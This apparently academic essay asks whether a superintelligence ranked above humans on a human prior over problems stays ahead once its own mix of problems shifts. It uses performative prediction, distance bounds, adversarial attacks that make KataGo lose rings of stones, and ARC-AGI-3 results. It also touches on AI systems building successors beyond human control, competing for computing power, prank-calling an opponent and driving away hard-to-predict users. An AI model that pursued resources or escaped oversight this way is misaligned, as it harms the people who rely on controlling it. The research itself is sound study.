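When ε reaches 1, S contains every possible prior, including those that put all their weight on a single class. The system can then rank above people only if it is not behind in any class. If S contains every prior over individual problems, the rule becomes dominance. Doing worse than people on one problem is enough to break the ranking, because some prior puts all its weight on that problem. If the system does no worse on any problem, no weighted average of the differences can be negative. Adding priors to S can only remove a "ranks at least as high" verdict, so the order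 gets closer to dominance as S grows. Over all computable environments, no strict rankings would be left, since Leike and Hutter proved that no agent dominates another there, so the evaluator has to stop adding priors before that point.

A panel could help to choose the priors under which a system must outperform humans. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) describes how a group that decides by unanimity can act like one decision maker, whose set of priors contains the members' own priors and all mixtures of them. A system that is ahead under every member's prior is also ahead under every mixture, because its advantage under a mixture is a weighted average of its advantages under the members' priors.

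An evaluator who needs a verdict on every pair can compare each agent's lowest score across the priors in S. This *maxmin* rule can complete the unanimity rule, as Gilboa and colleagues show, though they acknowledge that many people find it too extreme. With 60 percent of the weight in dispute, the lowest score is 0.414 for the system and 0.430 for people, so maxmin ranks people first even though the system is ahead under the original prior. Leaving the pair unranked seems more honest.

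Chilson and Schwitzgebel could still answer that someone has to divide the problems into classes before anyone can weight them, and they consider an unbiased division hopeless. The 53 percent depends heavily on how the problems are divided. Suppose that within everyday planning, people always solve one kind of problem and the system never does, while the class averages stay the same. A critic who can put the disputed weight on that kind of problem alone needs only about 10 percent to erase the lead. A strange intelligence would have such gaps. A defender can reply that no reasonable prior puts a tenth of its weight on one odd failure, but that is a judgement about what is reasonable, and the rule was supposed to reduce the need for such judgements.

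An evaluator can define success(A, x) as how well A does on problem x after a fixed amount of practice, and then apply the same rule. Goldfeder and colleagues, who could object to a score that measures only what a system can do today, would presumably welcome this change. They would also want S to include useful problems that people can't solve at all, and someone would have to decide which ones are useful.

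Everyone who proposes a prior for S is human. A panel of nurses, physicists and farmers would disagree about a great deal, but they would all give weight to problems they could imagine having. If a system came out ahead under all their priors, its lead wouldn't depend on one person's tastes, though the whole set could still favour human tasks and surroundings.

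## Why a superintelligence would meet different problems

The human brain evolved among people who hunted, gathered food and outwitted one another. A prior over problems estimated from life on the savanna would have given debugging a weight of zero, yet some of those people's descendants now write software. Eliezer Yudkowsky's wiki entry *General intelligence* describes programmers as using "savanna-specialized tiger-evasion modules" such as the visual cortex, and gives this as one reason people program so badly.

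People largely created these new problems themselves. Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct, but a person can look at both and imagine a gigantic dam with a honeycomb inside. Anyone who builds that dam then has to maintain it. A superintelligence could presumably change its way of life much further and faster than people have. Its *shifted prior* is the distribution of problems it would itself meet.

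### Problems that depend on the agent

The score gives each problem x a weight P(x) that doesn't depend on who faces the problem. This works for measuring how well a system does on human problems. Measuring how well it would do on the problems it would meet itself requires P(x | π), the weight of x given the system's *policy* π, which is its rule for what to do in each situation. The policy matters because a system's actions affect which problems it meets. For example, a cautious driver and a reckless one make emergency stops at different rates, even on the same roads.

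*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies a simple version of this dependence in machine learning, where a predictor changes the outcomes it predicts. For example, if a bank predicts that an applicant is likely to default, it charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. In the paper's notation, deploying a model with settings θ produces data from a distribution D(θ), so the model that best fits the old data may not fit the new data.

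Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin. Suppose the coin lands heads 70 percent of the time if the model predicts 50 percent, and each percentage point added to the prediction raises the true chance by 0.2 points. A model that predicts 70 percent then makes the true chance 74 percent. After retraining on the new tosses, it predicts 74 percent, which makes the true chance 74.8 percent. With further rounds, the prediction and the true chance converge to 75 percent. They call such a model *performatively stable* because it is the best model for the data it produces.

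A stable model doesn't necessarily have the lowest error. If the model predicts 83 percent, the coin lands heads about 77 percent of the time. The prediction is too high, but a more lopsided coin is easier to predict, so the average squared error falls from 0.188 to 0.183. An agent scored only on the problems it brings about can therefore raise its score by making them easier. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives the example of a system that recommends content, which can get better at predicting clicks by understanding its users or by driving away the ones who are hard to predict.

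Perdomo and colleagues also define *decoupled* risk as one model's error on the data that another model produces. Testing a superintelligence on the human prior is similar, because it scores the machine on problems that come from human lives.

The comparison with prediction has limits. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles at a stable point if, among other conditions, similar models produce similar data. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) reports that almost all research in the area has assumed that predictions influence outcomes weakly and smoothly. A superintelligence's influence might be neither weak nor smooth. However, *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) drops the assumption of weak, smooth influence and proves that a broad class of learning algorithms still reaches stability.

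A more serious difference is that the mix of problems a superintelligence meets depends on history as well as policy. In the framework of Perdomo and colleagues, the same model produces the same distribution whenever someone deploys it. But a system that eradicates a disease in its first year won't meet that disease in its tenth, even if its policy stays the same. The mix may therefore never settle into a single shifted prior.

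A change in the mix of problems is different from a change in the agent's beliefs. AIXI revises its belief prior after every observation, but *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015) points out that this kind of induction concerns only the agent's knowledge and assumes an environment that exists independently of the observer. Krueger and colleagues mention a crash-prediction system that learned from summer data and then encounters snowy roads. The system may need to revise its beliefs, but it didn't cause the snow. By contrast, a collision alarm that helps drivers brake in time leaves fewer collisions to predict, so it changes P(x | π) even if it never learns anything.

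### What would change the mix

An agent that can solve some problems easily and permanently will soon run out of them. Suppose a system starts with 90 easy problems and 10 hard ones, and permanently solves 99 percent of the easy ones and 20 percent of the hard ones. On average, 0.9 easy problems and 8 hard ones are left. If no new problems arrive, the share of hard problems has risen from 10 percent to about 90 percent. If the system's chance of solving each kind stays the same, its success rate on the remaining problems falls from 0.91 to 0.28, although it is as capable as before.

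Human researchers may already experience this effect. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of a chapter of Bostrom's book, describes it in work on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. The discoverers won a Nobel Prize for placing graphene on a base, attaching a few wires and taking measurements at low temperature. Later, a publishable experiment could involve sandwiching boron nitride between two sheets of graphene, attaching wires in exact places and destroying the base, while keeping every surface smooth. The commenter had done one of the easy experiments and could not do another that simple.

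Another commenter replies that when returns fall, researchers work on better tools until returns rise again, so problems need not keep getting harder relative to the people working on them. Many problems also come back however well anyone solves them, such as the daily need for dinner. The greater difficulty of the remaining problems therefore matters much more for research and prevention than for everyday upkeep.

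New abilities also create new problems. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* imagines someone in the eleventh century looking at the blueprint of a modern air conditioner and not recognising it as a solution. That person had hot summers but never had to trace a refrigerant leak or keep a power grid running in a heatwave. Arbital expects a sufficiently advanced AI to find solutions that are just as unfamiliar to us, at least in areas where we don't know all the rules. If so, nobody can list in advance the problems those solutions would bring.

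A superintelligence can also have new options for solving an old problem. *General intelligence* describes an AI that has to win a Go match. Once it has learned about people, sleep and telephones, it could wake its opponent with a prank call the night before. For this AI, winning at Go includes problems about human psychology that AlphaGo never had.

The problems would also change because software is fast, can be copied and can last a long time. Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital over biological intelligence, all of which grow with more computing power. The last column of the table below is an inference about how each would affect the mix of problems.

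| Advantage | What it allows | Likely effect on the mix |
|---|---|---|
| Faster input and output | Reading several books in seconds | Less time searching documents, more waiting for people to reply |
| Faster internal processing | More reasoning in the same time | Physical experiments become very long waits |
| Larger memory | Memorising large parts of the internet | Few problems caused by forgetting |
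| Independence from hardware | Moving to another computer, perhaps while running | No ageing body, but computers to maintain and replace |
| Exact copying | Backing up, starting and pausing copies at will | No replacements to train, but choices about how many copies to run |
| Sharing experience | Copies learning from each other's records | Less teaching, but more mistakes that all copies share |

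A system that thinks 10,000 times as fast as a person could do 27 years' worth of human thinking while it waits a day for cells to grow in a dish. Genewein and colleagues count real time among the limits on any superintelligence, because experiments on organisms or economies can't be rushed unless someone can simulate them accurately enough. The system would therefore have to decide which experiments are worth 27 years of thought, a problem human scientists don't face when they wait for cells to grow.

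Even if a superintelligence shared our surroundings, it could meet different problems because it had different goals. In a kitchen, a person's problem is mostly how to cook dinner, but a system whose goal is to get as much computing power as possible would be concerned with the power socket and the risk of fire. In Goertzel's formula, the weights on goals would change even if the weights on environments didn't.

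Hutter (2012) argues in *Can Intelligence Explode?* that the goal of acquiring computing resources would tend to spread. Digital minds that want resources will usually get more of them than minds that don't, so a society of competing minds would soon consist mainly of minds that want resources, whatever goals its designers started with. Hutter allows that a world with a single mind, or a tightly regulated society, could be quite different. His argument is also weaker if people keep control over which systems get copied.

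In the worked example, contests with equally able rivals had a weight of 0.01 because people rarely face a superhuman rival. A superintelligence might face one every day. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) uses Go to show how much difference one rival makes. Someone playing alone on a 19 × 19 board, trying to surround as much territory as possible, only has to learn to place stones along the edge. Adding a second player with white stones turns this puzzle into Go, which has occupied people for millennia.

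Leibo and colleagues argue that solving one social problem often creates another, because opponents adapt. Partners also create new problems, since they must coordinate and agree on how to divide the work. But the new problems aren't always harder. In rock-paper-scissors, players can adapt to each other forever and keep meeting the same three challenges.

*On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments* (Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo, 2012) describes a prior that takes account of this, called the *Darwin-Wallace distribution*. It starts by weighting both the surroundings and the other agents in them by simplicity, so most of these agents are very simple. The agents then interact, and those that earn little reward are more likely to drop out. The next generation of problems has the same weights on surroundings but more capable agents. An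 agent that competes for food in a maze could therefore find the same maze harder in every generation.

Part of the motivation was an earlier test in which people met hardly any other agents and scored about as well as fairly simple programs. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues suggest that the lack of social problems may explain this result. They also say that the evolutionary process appears intractable, so it is more useful for illustrating the shift than for calculating it.

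Superintelligences could often face rivals of equal ability, which even AIXI could not model in the original theory. Genewein and colleagues explain that AIXI considers only computable environments but is itself uncomputable, so none of its hypotheses can contain another AIXI. Recent work extends the theory to allow for such rivals.

A superintelligence may also have to design its successors. Hutter expects that AI systems, if they are motivated to, will eventually build further AI systems beyond our control. A designer can't predict exactly what a more capable successor will do, because otherwise the designer could make the same choices itself. Similarly, a chess programmer who loses to her own program can't predict its next move, but she can be fairly sure that it will win. If the successor will control the designer's resources, the designer also needs to know what the successor will try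 to achieve. AI developers already face an early form of this problem, but it makes up almost none of the problems humans face.

### Different forms and an extreme case

These causes would affect some superintelligences more than others. According to the chapter summary in *Superintelligence 5*, Bostrom distinguishes three forms. A *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind can do, but faster. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller minds working together. A *quality superintelligence* can do intellectual tasks that people can't do in practice, but isn't necessarily faster or better at other tasks.

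Long waits would mainly be a problem for a speed superintelligence, and Bostrom suggests that it might cope partly by being very small or living in a virtual world. A collective superintelligence would have to divide up its work and keep its members in agreement, as a company does. Companies tend to be slower than the people in them, according to the summary. If someone steals chewing gum from a shop, an employee can react at once, but the company has to prepare for theft in advance by setting up procedures and incentives for its staff, which may take months or years. A quality superintelligence might spend much of its time on problems that appear in no human record.

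Bostrom argues that each of the three forms of superintelligence could eventually lead to the others, so they can all indirectly carry out the same tasks. This might make their problems more alike in the long run. But a system may have no reason to become another form, and until it does, the three forms would need different priors.

Hutter's paper describes a more extreme case, a society of software minds living inside a computed world. If they are isolated from the outside and know the program that runs their world, they have no reason to look for a theory of everything, because they already have it. Copying an object takes almost no effort. Genewein and colleagues add that death might matter very little, since a perfect backup could take over. But the inhabitants may be unable to discover new physics, and they can't build a faster computer if the amount of computing power is fixed. If someone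 outside sped up the whole world uniformly, they wouldn't notice.

Hunger and ageing would have almost no weight in such a world, while competition for computing power would have a great deal. But Hutter thinks the society might still resemble ours at first, with its own inventions, fashions and art. Its computers would also still be physical, and someone would have to build and power them.

### How large is the change?

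Most of these causes assume that a superintelligence acts on its own initiative. A system that only answers human requests would meet a mix of problems much closer to the human one, so most of the caveat would not apply to it. It would not add problems from its own goals, and it would deal with rivals or successors only when someone asked it to.

Some of the shift would remain, because people don't request help with problems in proportion to how often they have them. They use a calculator for long division but not for 2 + 2. As a system solved more of their problems, they would stop asking about those problems and start asking for things they had never thought possible. A single request to cure a disease could also involve thousands of smaller problems that no human researcher has had, such as coordinating ten thousand copies of oneself.

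A system that serves people can also change what they want. Krueger and colleagues simulated a recommender whose users' interests drift in response to what they see. In some runs, a second layer of training regularly replaced the worst of several recommenders with altered copies of the best. Users' interests then drifted earlier, faster and further, even though the measure of success was the same. The experiment shows that the training method can increase the drift without anyone asking for it. It doesn't show how much real users change, because the drift was built into the simulation.

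Another objection is that physics and mathematics are the same for everyone. This alone removes almost none of the shift in weights, because physics and mathematics limit which problems an agent can solve but don't determine how often it meets each one. For example, no system can send a signal faster than light, or write a program that works out whether any given program will ever stop. But people and octopuses live under the same physics and spend their days very differently.

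*General intelligence* is more persuasive about what different problems have in common. It imagines an ancient Greek who thinks that captaining a ship and working as a smith are unrelated skills, although both involve controlling movement in real time and correcting errors. The entry argues that we tend to underestimate such similarities because we see what a task looks like but know little about the mental work it requires. If an evaluator described problems by that mental work, a superintelligence's mix of problems might look much more like ours.

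This probably removes much of the caveat for engineering and research, but less of it for contests between equals. Those can remain difficult however familiar the skills are, because the rival has the same skills. According to the entry, some tasks also have specialised solutions, since programs became superhuman at Go without general intelligence.

An evaluator could instead try to include the change in the prior from the start. Genewein and colleagues partly do this when they suggest weighting tasks by current and future human interest. If superintelligences exist, people will care a great deal about how superintelligences treat their rivals and what successors they build, so both kinds of problem belong in the prior. This weighting leaves out only the problems that matter to the machine alone, so in principle it removes much of the difference between the two mixes.

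In practice, someone has to estimate the weights. A scholar in 1800 who wanted to cover all future human interests should have given some weight to debugging software, but could not have known how much, or even what software was. Future interests also depend on which systems people build and what those systems do. The evaluator would therefore need to predict the effects of a superintelligence's policy before choosing the weights to judge it by.

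## Whether superiority survives the change of problems

Nobody knows which problems a superintelligence would meet, but an evaluator can assume a shifted prior and recalculate the scores. A system keeps its *superiority* if it still does better than humans on the new mix of problems. It has *adequacy* if it succeeds often enough to get by, regardless of how humans would have done in its place. Someone who always loses to a phone at chess is inferior at chess but still gets by, and a system could do better than humans on the new mix but fail too often to get by.

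### Two shifts of the worked example

Suppose the system from the four-class example spends most of its time on contests with equally able rivals, or nearly all of it. If its success rates and those of humans stay the same, the scores change as follows:

| Class of problem | Human success | System success | Human prior | Mostly contests | Nearly all contests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday planning | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0 |
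| Social judgement | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Technical research | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Contests with equally able rivals | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Human score | | | 0.774 | 0.295 | 0.21 |
| System score | | | 0.8855 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| Advantage | | | 0.1115 | 0.095 | −0.04 |

When most problems are contests, the system's advantage hardly changes, because the new mix also contains more research problems, where the system is far ahead. But its own success rate falls from 0.89 to 0.39, which an evaluator who looked only at the advantage would miss.

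Whether 0.39 is adequate depends on how much damage a failure does. Out of 100 problems in this mix, the system would lose 54 contests on average. If each loss destroyed a tenth of its remaining computers, it would end up with about 0.3 percent of its original number. Humans would lose 48 contests and, at the same rate, keep about 0.6 percent of theirs, so neither performance would be adequate.

When nearly all problems are contests, humans do better, by 0.21 to 0.17. If the mix contains only research and contests, humans do better once contests make up more than five-sixths of it. If the mix contains no research, that threshold falls to a third.

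A reversal is possible only if humans do better than the system on some class of problem. The human success rate of 0.20 in contests may be too high, because a person in the system's position would also face its rivals. If that cut the human rate to 0.05, the system would be ahead in every row, and no change of weights could reverse the order.

### How far the mix can move

The *total variation distance* between two priors P and Q measures how different they are:

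TV(P, Q) = ½ Σₓ |P(x) − Q(x)|

The distance between two priors is the amount of weight that has to move to turn one into the other. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no problems in common. Changing the human prior to "mostly contests" takes 0.45 from planning and 0.30 from social judgement, and adds 0.16 to research and 0.59 to contests, so the distance is 0.75. The distance from the human prior to "nearly all contests" is 0.89.

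The distance limits how much the advantage can change. Let d(x) be the system's success on problem x minus the human success. Moving an amount of weight w from problem x to problem y changes the advantage by w · [d(y) − d(x)]. The difference in brackets can't be larger than R, the gap between the highest and lowest values of d. Since the total weight moved is TV(P, Q),

|advantage(A, Q) − advantage(A, P)| ≤ R · TV(P, Q)

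In the example, d ranges from −0.10 for contests to 0.50 for research, so R is 0.60. The advantage of 0.1115 under the human prior therefore guarantees a lead only for distances below 0.1115/0.60, or about 0.19. Both shifts are much larger than this.

Beyond that distance the system may still be ahead, as it is at 0.75. The bound assumes the worst case, in which all the weight that moves goes from research to contests, but research has only 0.14 of the weight. An evaluator who knows the individual rows can calculate that at least 0.32 of the weight has to move before the lead disappears. The earlier test with a set of priors gave a higher figure, 0.53, because the critic there had to take weight from all the classes in proportion.

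The same reasoning applies to adequacy. The system's own success rates range from 0.10 to 0.95, a gap of 0.85. If adequacy requires a score of 0.80, the human prior guarantees it only up to a distance of about 0.10. In this case, superiority is guaranteed up to a larger distance.

These guarantees are optimistic because they assume that each class has one success rate. Across individual problems, d could range from −1 to 1. R would then be 2, and a lead would be guaranteed only up to a distance of about 0.06. If the system faced only problems that no human has ever had, the distance would be 1 and the bound would be useless.

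### A superhuman player that loses to a bad one

In the board game Go, ordinary people do better than a superhuman system on one class of problem. Players take turns placing stones and capture a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned mainly by playing against itself and is far stronger than any human.

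Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary program to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When searching ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run that network on any position, but they did not use its internal weights.

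The first adversary won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues then prevented KataGo from passing until passing could no longer affect the result, and trained a new adversary. The new adversary got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and let the whole ring be captured. It won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo with enough search to be superhuman, and 72 percent when KataGo searched ten million positions per move.

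The adversary plays Go badly and loses to amateurs. Suppose KataGo wins 3 percent of its games against the adversary and every game against professionals, while an amateur always beats the adversary and always loses to professionals. KataGo then has a higher average win rate than the amateur until the adversary makes up about 51 percent of the opponents. In human play the adversary's share is almost zero, because hardly anyone plays like that. A rival that wanted to beat KataGo could raise that share to 100 percent by playing like the adversary in every game.

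These first results are out of date. In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested the resulting networks and tried two further defences. First, they alternated between training an attacker and training the defender, for nine rounds. Second, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a transformer, in case the old type caused the weakness. The 27 percent figure below comes from *Beyond the Board*, an account of the work by the research organisation FAR.AI.

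| Program under attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo in December 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same network | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo in May 2024, with further such training | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The attackers and their training differ, so the table can't show which defence is best. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack is fairly easy. The developer's training, for example, produced a network that never lost to the original adversary. But every defended program still lost many games to newly trained attackers, mostly through other versions of the ring. These variations look minor to people, who can easily defend against all of them.

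One attacker exploited a new weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't legally recapture. The attacker won 91 percent of games against the December 2023 network when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, well above the 64 that Tseng and colleagues consider enough for superhuman play. More search helps KataGo in some cases. An attacker that won 81 percent of games against the nine-round defender at 512 positions per move won only 4 percent at 4,096.

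The problem was apparently still open in 2025 and 2026. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) cites the original win rate of more than 97 percent and describes a way to find, without training an opponent, situations in which a program plays badly. This could help defenders too, because in the nine-round experiment finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them. Release notes for KataGo (2026) list experimental support for training transformers, but Tseng and colleagues' transformer was also vulnerable. There seems to be no published test of these attacks on the networks of 2026, so it is unclear how well they still work.

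### Superior and still losing

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo 2–1 (The Korea Times, *Humans strike back*, 2026). He had a two-stone handicap, a head start worth about 18 points. Son reports in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* that Shin chose the handicap because "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game".

This is a different kind of failure from the ring. Probably no human could give the best player in the world two stones and do better than KataGo did. KataGo was still superior to humans at this problem, but it won only one of the three games. Three games are a small sample, and Shin said he wasn't confident he could beat KataGo consistently with this handicap.

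Arbital uses almost the same match as an example, suggesting that a superhuman Go player might beat the best human despite a two-stone handicap, and that a sufficiently powerful AI might similarly win a real conflict from a weak position. Only the first of the three games fits that description. A large enough disadvantage can cancel out any lead in skill, and a superintelligence whose rivals have more computers might be in KataGo's position.

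### New games without instructions

KataGo couldn't learn from its losses to the adversary because its network was frozen. ARC-AGI-3, a test that ARC Prize released in March 2026, does let a system learn as it goes. It consists of turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to find out what each action does and what counts as winning. Humans can solve all of the games. The best score by a frontier model at the test's release was about 0.5 percent.

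Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard *harness*, the software that connects a model to the games, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. This harness carries forward only the notes the model selects. Astra scored 99.9 percent with a second harness that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

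The difference in memory affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 percent on the second harness, well above its best result on the standard one. An evaluator therefore has to decide whether the memory is part of the agent. Including it seems fair when comparing a machine with people, who also remember their earlier thoughts. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies.

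The score also depends on how many actions a player needs. With the second harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96 percent of levels. That median comes from tests on about 500 members of the public and counts only those who completed the level. The original baseline was the second-best human, but ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that one unlucky early choice could then dominate a player's score. The result shows that Astra learns these games in fewer moves than a typical person, but not that it beats the best people.

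Astra's methods show how a system can adapt. In one run it could write and execute code while playing a maze game with guards and moving patrols. It started with a program for finding routes, added rules for combat, modelled the patrols and checked its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists another agent, Tycho, that can have a model of each game built and tested. In July it scored 100 percent on the public demonstration games, but its developers could study those games in advance, and ARC Prize leaves it to others to check such results.

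In March, models did far worse than people on unfamiliar games, even though they already did better than people on many other tests. By September, models were ahead on the games too, but these were newer models that had replaced the March ones, so AI companies did much of the adapting. A superintelligence that met new problems on its own would have to do all the adapting itself.

The games are also easier in important ways than the problems a superintelligence would face. ARC Prize notes that the games' rules are deterministic and their goals closed-ended. No rival studies Astra between levels to find its weaknesses. The test also includes no games that humans can't solve.

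### Can the system learn its way back?

The calculations above keep success rates fixed while the weights change. A general learner would get better at the problems it met most often, and a small improvement could keep it ahead. For example, raising its success rate in contests from 0.10 to the human rate of 0.20 would rule out a reversal.

Adequacy is harder to restore. With that improvement, the system's score under "mostly contests" rises only from 0.39 to 0.45. Its rivals can also learn, and if everyone improves equally, nobody wins more often. Ten equally able competitors for a single prize should each expect a success rate of 0.10. Even if every contest had only two sides and the system won half of them, its score would be 0.63.

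New problems are hard for humans too, often harder than for a machine. In Shin's first game, KataGo's second move was one that people hardly ever play. Shin thought it might have been a one-point mistake, but he told reporters that it made a month of preparation useless, and he lost. In the second game he followed a known sequence for more than 50 moves, until a quarter of the board was settled. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*, this left less room for complications. Shin did better after making the problem more familiar, which people might not be able to do with a superintelligence's problems.

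A broad lead also makes a reversal less likely. If a system does better than humans on thousands of different kinds of problem, it probably has abilities that carry over to new ones. Humans would come out ahead only if the new mix put a lot of weight on the problems where they still do better, which is unlikely if the mix changed for reasons unrelated to the system's weaknesses.

These are good reasons to expect a superintelligence to stay ahead of humans on most new problems, but they are weaker for problems it can't practise on. Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, reviews research on human experts and concludes that skill doesn't develop without useful feedback. Weather forecasters, test pilots and chess masters, who tend to learn quickly whether they were right, perform well, while parole officers, stockbrokers and intelligence analysts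 perform badly however long they have done the job. A superintelligence might get plenty of feedback on its experiments but very little on whether a successor it designed will still share its goals in a century.

A superintelligence also has to survive its mistakes. Sotala retells the story of a fire lieutenant whose crew was spraying water on what looked like an ordinary kitchen fire. The water wasn't working, and the room was too hot and too quiet. He ordered everyone out, and the floor then collapsed into a burning basement he hadn't known about. He would have died if he had waited for clearer feedback, but his experience of ordinary fires let him notice in time that this one was different.

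Suppose a system needs ten losses to learn how to win a new kind of contest, and each loss has a 20 percent chance of destroying it. It has about an 11 percent chance of surviving all ten. At 1 percent per loss, its chance of survival is about 90 percent. Backup copies would make many errors survivable, but they wouldn't help if a rival took over the computers that hold them. Even AIXI, the ideal learner, can lose everything with its first action in the wrong environment.

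### Rivals that look for weaknesses

A reversal also no longer needs a coincidence when the system faces equally able rivals, because they can look for the exceptions and steer the system towards them. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, suppose a player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1, this player gains an average of 0.25 points per round against someone who always plays scissors, while a player who chooses all three equally often averages zero. A test against that opponent would rank the first player higher, but a rival who notices the preference for rock can always play paper and gain an average of 0.25 points per round.

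*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that tests against fixed opponents can reward brittle agents. It instead measures *exploitability*, the average amount that players could gain by switching to their best reply to the others. Researchers can calculate this exactly in small games. Go, with around 10¹⁷² possible states, is too large for that, so they can only train an attacker and see how well it does, and a better attacker might succeed even if that one fails.

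In *Coevolutionary Free Lunches*, Wolpert and Macready judge a champion by its result against the opponent that does best against it, so they need no prior over opponents. Their earlier theorem does not apply under this standard, because some ways of choosing a champion beat others even on average over all possible games. For example, a candidate that has already lost to some opponent has a loss as its worst result, so a designer who rejects such candidates does better than one who picks them. But this protects only against opponents the designer has tried, and Tseng and colleagues found roughly the same with KataGo.

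Practice alone doesn't solve this. In idealised versions of self-play, a program eventually becomes unexploitable, but KataGo still had the weakness after training on an enormous number of games against itself. Tseng and colleagues suspect that playing only an opponent with the same strength and way of thinking discourages exploration, and they suggest training against a wider variety of opponents. In *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), methods of this kind generally made programs for a two-player game harder to exploit, but a newly trained exploiter still beat all of them more than half the time.

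A superintelligence might look for its own weaknesses before its rivals did, which KataGo could not do. This is probably the best reason to doubt that the Go results will carry over. But the rivals could search just as well, and they need to find only one weakness it missed.

### Better than every human estimate

Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to be efficient relative to all of humanity, meaning that people could neither predict its errors nor improve on its plans. If this held for every problem, changing the problems could never give humans the higher expected success rate.

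KataGo is far above the human level on average but isn't efficient, because anyone who knows about the ring can predict its mistake and see a better move. Yudkowsky could reply that KataGo therefore isn't a superintelligence, even within Go. That reply is consistent, but it makes efficiency a condition for superintelligence. An evaluator would then have to show that humans couldn't do better on any of a system's problems, including the new ones, before calling it superintelligent.

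A commenter on the Arbital page thinks that Yudkowsky switches between discussing extremely powerful agents and intermediate ones, which are better than humans at some tasks and worse at others. It may be reasonable to expect the first kind to be efficient, but there is no assurance that the second kind is, and a system that is superintelligent on average under the human prior could be either.

Even complete efficiency would not imply adequacy, because efficiency is measured against humans. The best possible estimate for a fair coin is 50 percent, but anyone calling the next toss will still be wrong half the time. Arbital gives the example of searching for a single peak in an otherwise flat landscape too large to explore, where an advanced agent might do no better than a person. Long-range weather forecasting is a milder case. Sotala explains that small errors in the initial measurements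 grow over time, so forecasting further ahead can require exponentially more data. He adds that the existence of such limits doesn't show that humans are close to them. A superintelligence could therefore forecast much better than we do and still be wrong too often for its own plans to work.

Efficiency relative to humans also doesn't cover rival superintelligences, which might be able to predict errors that no human could. Contests with such rivals make up 60 percent of the problems in the milder of the two shifts.
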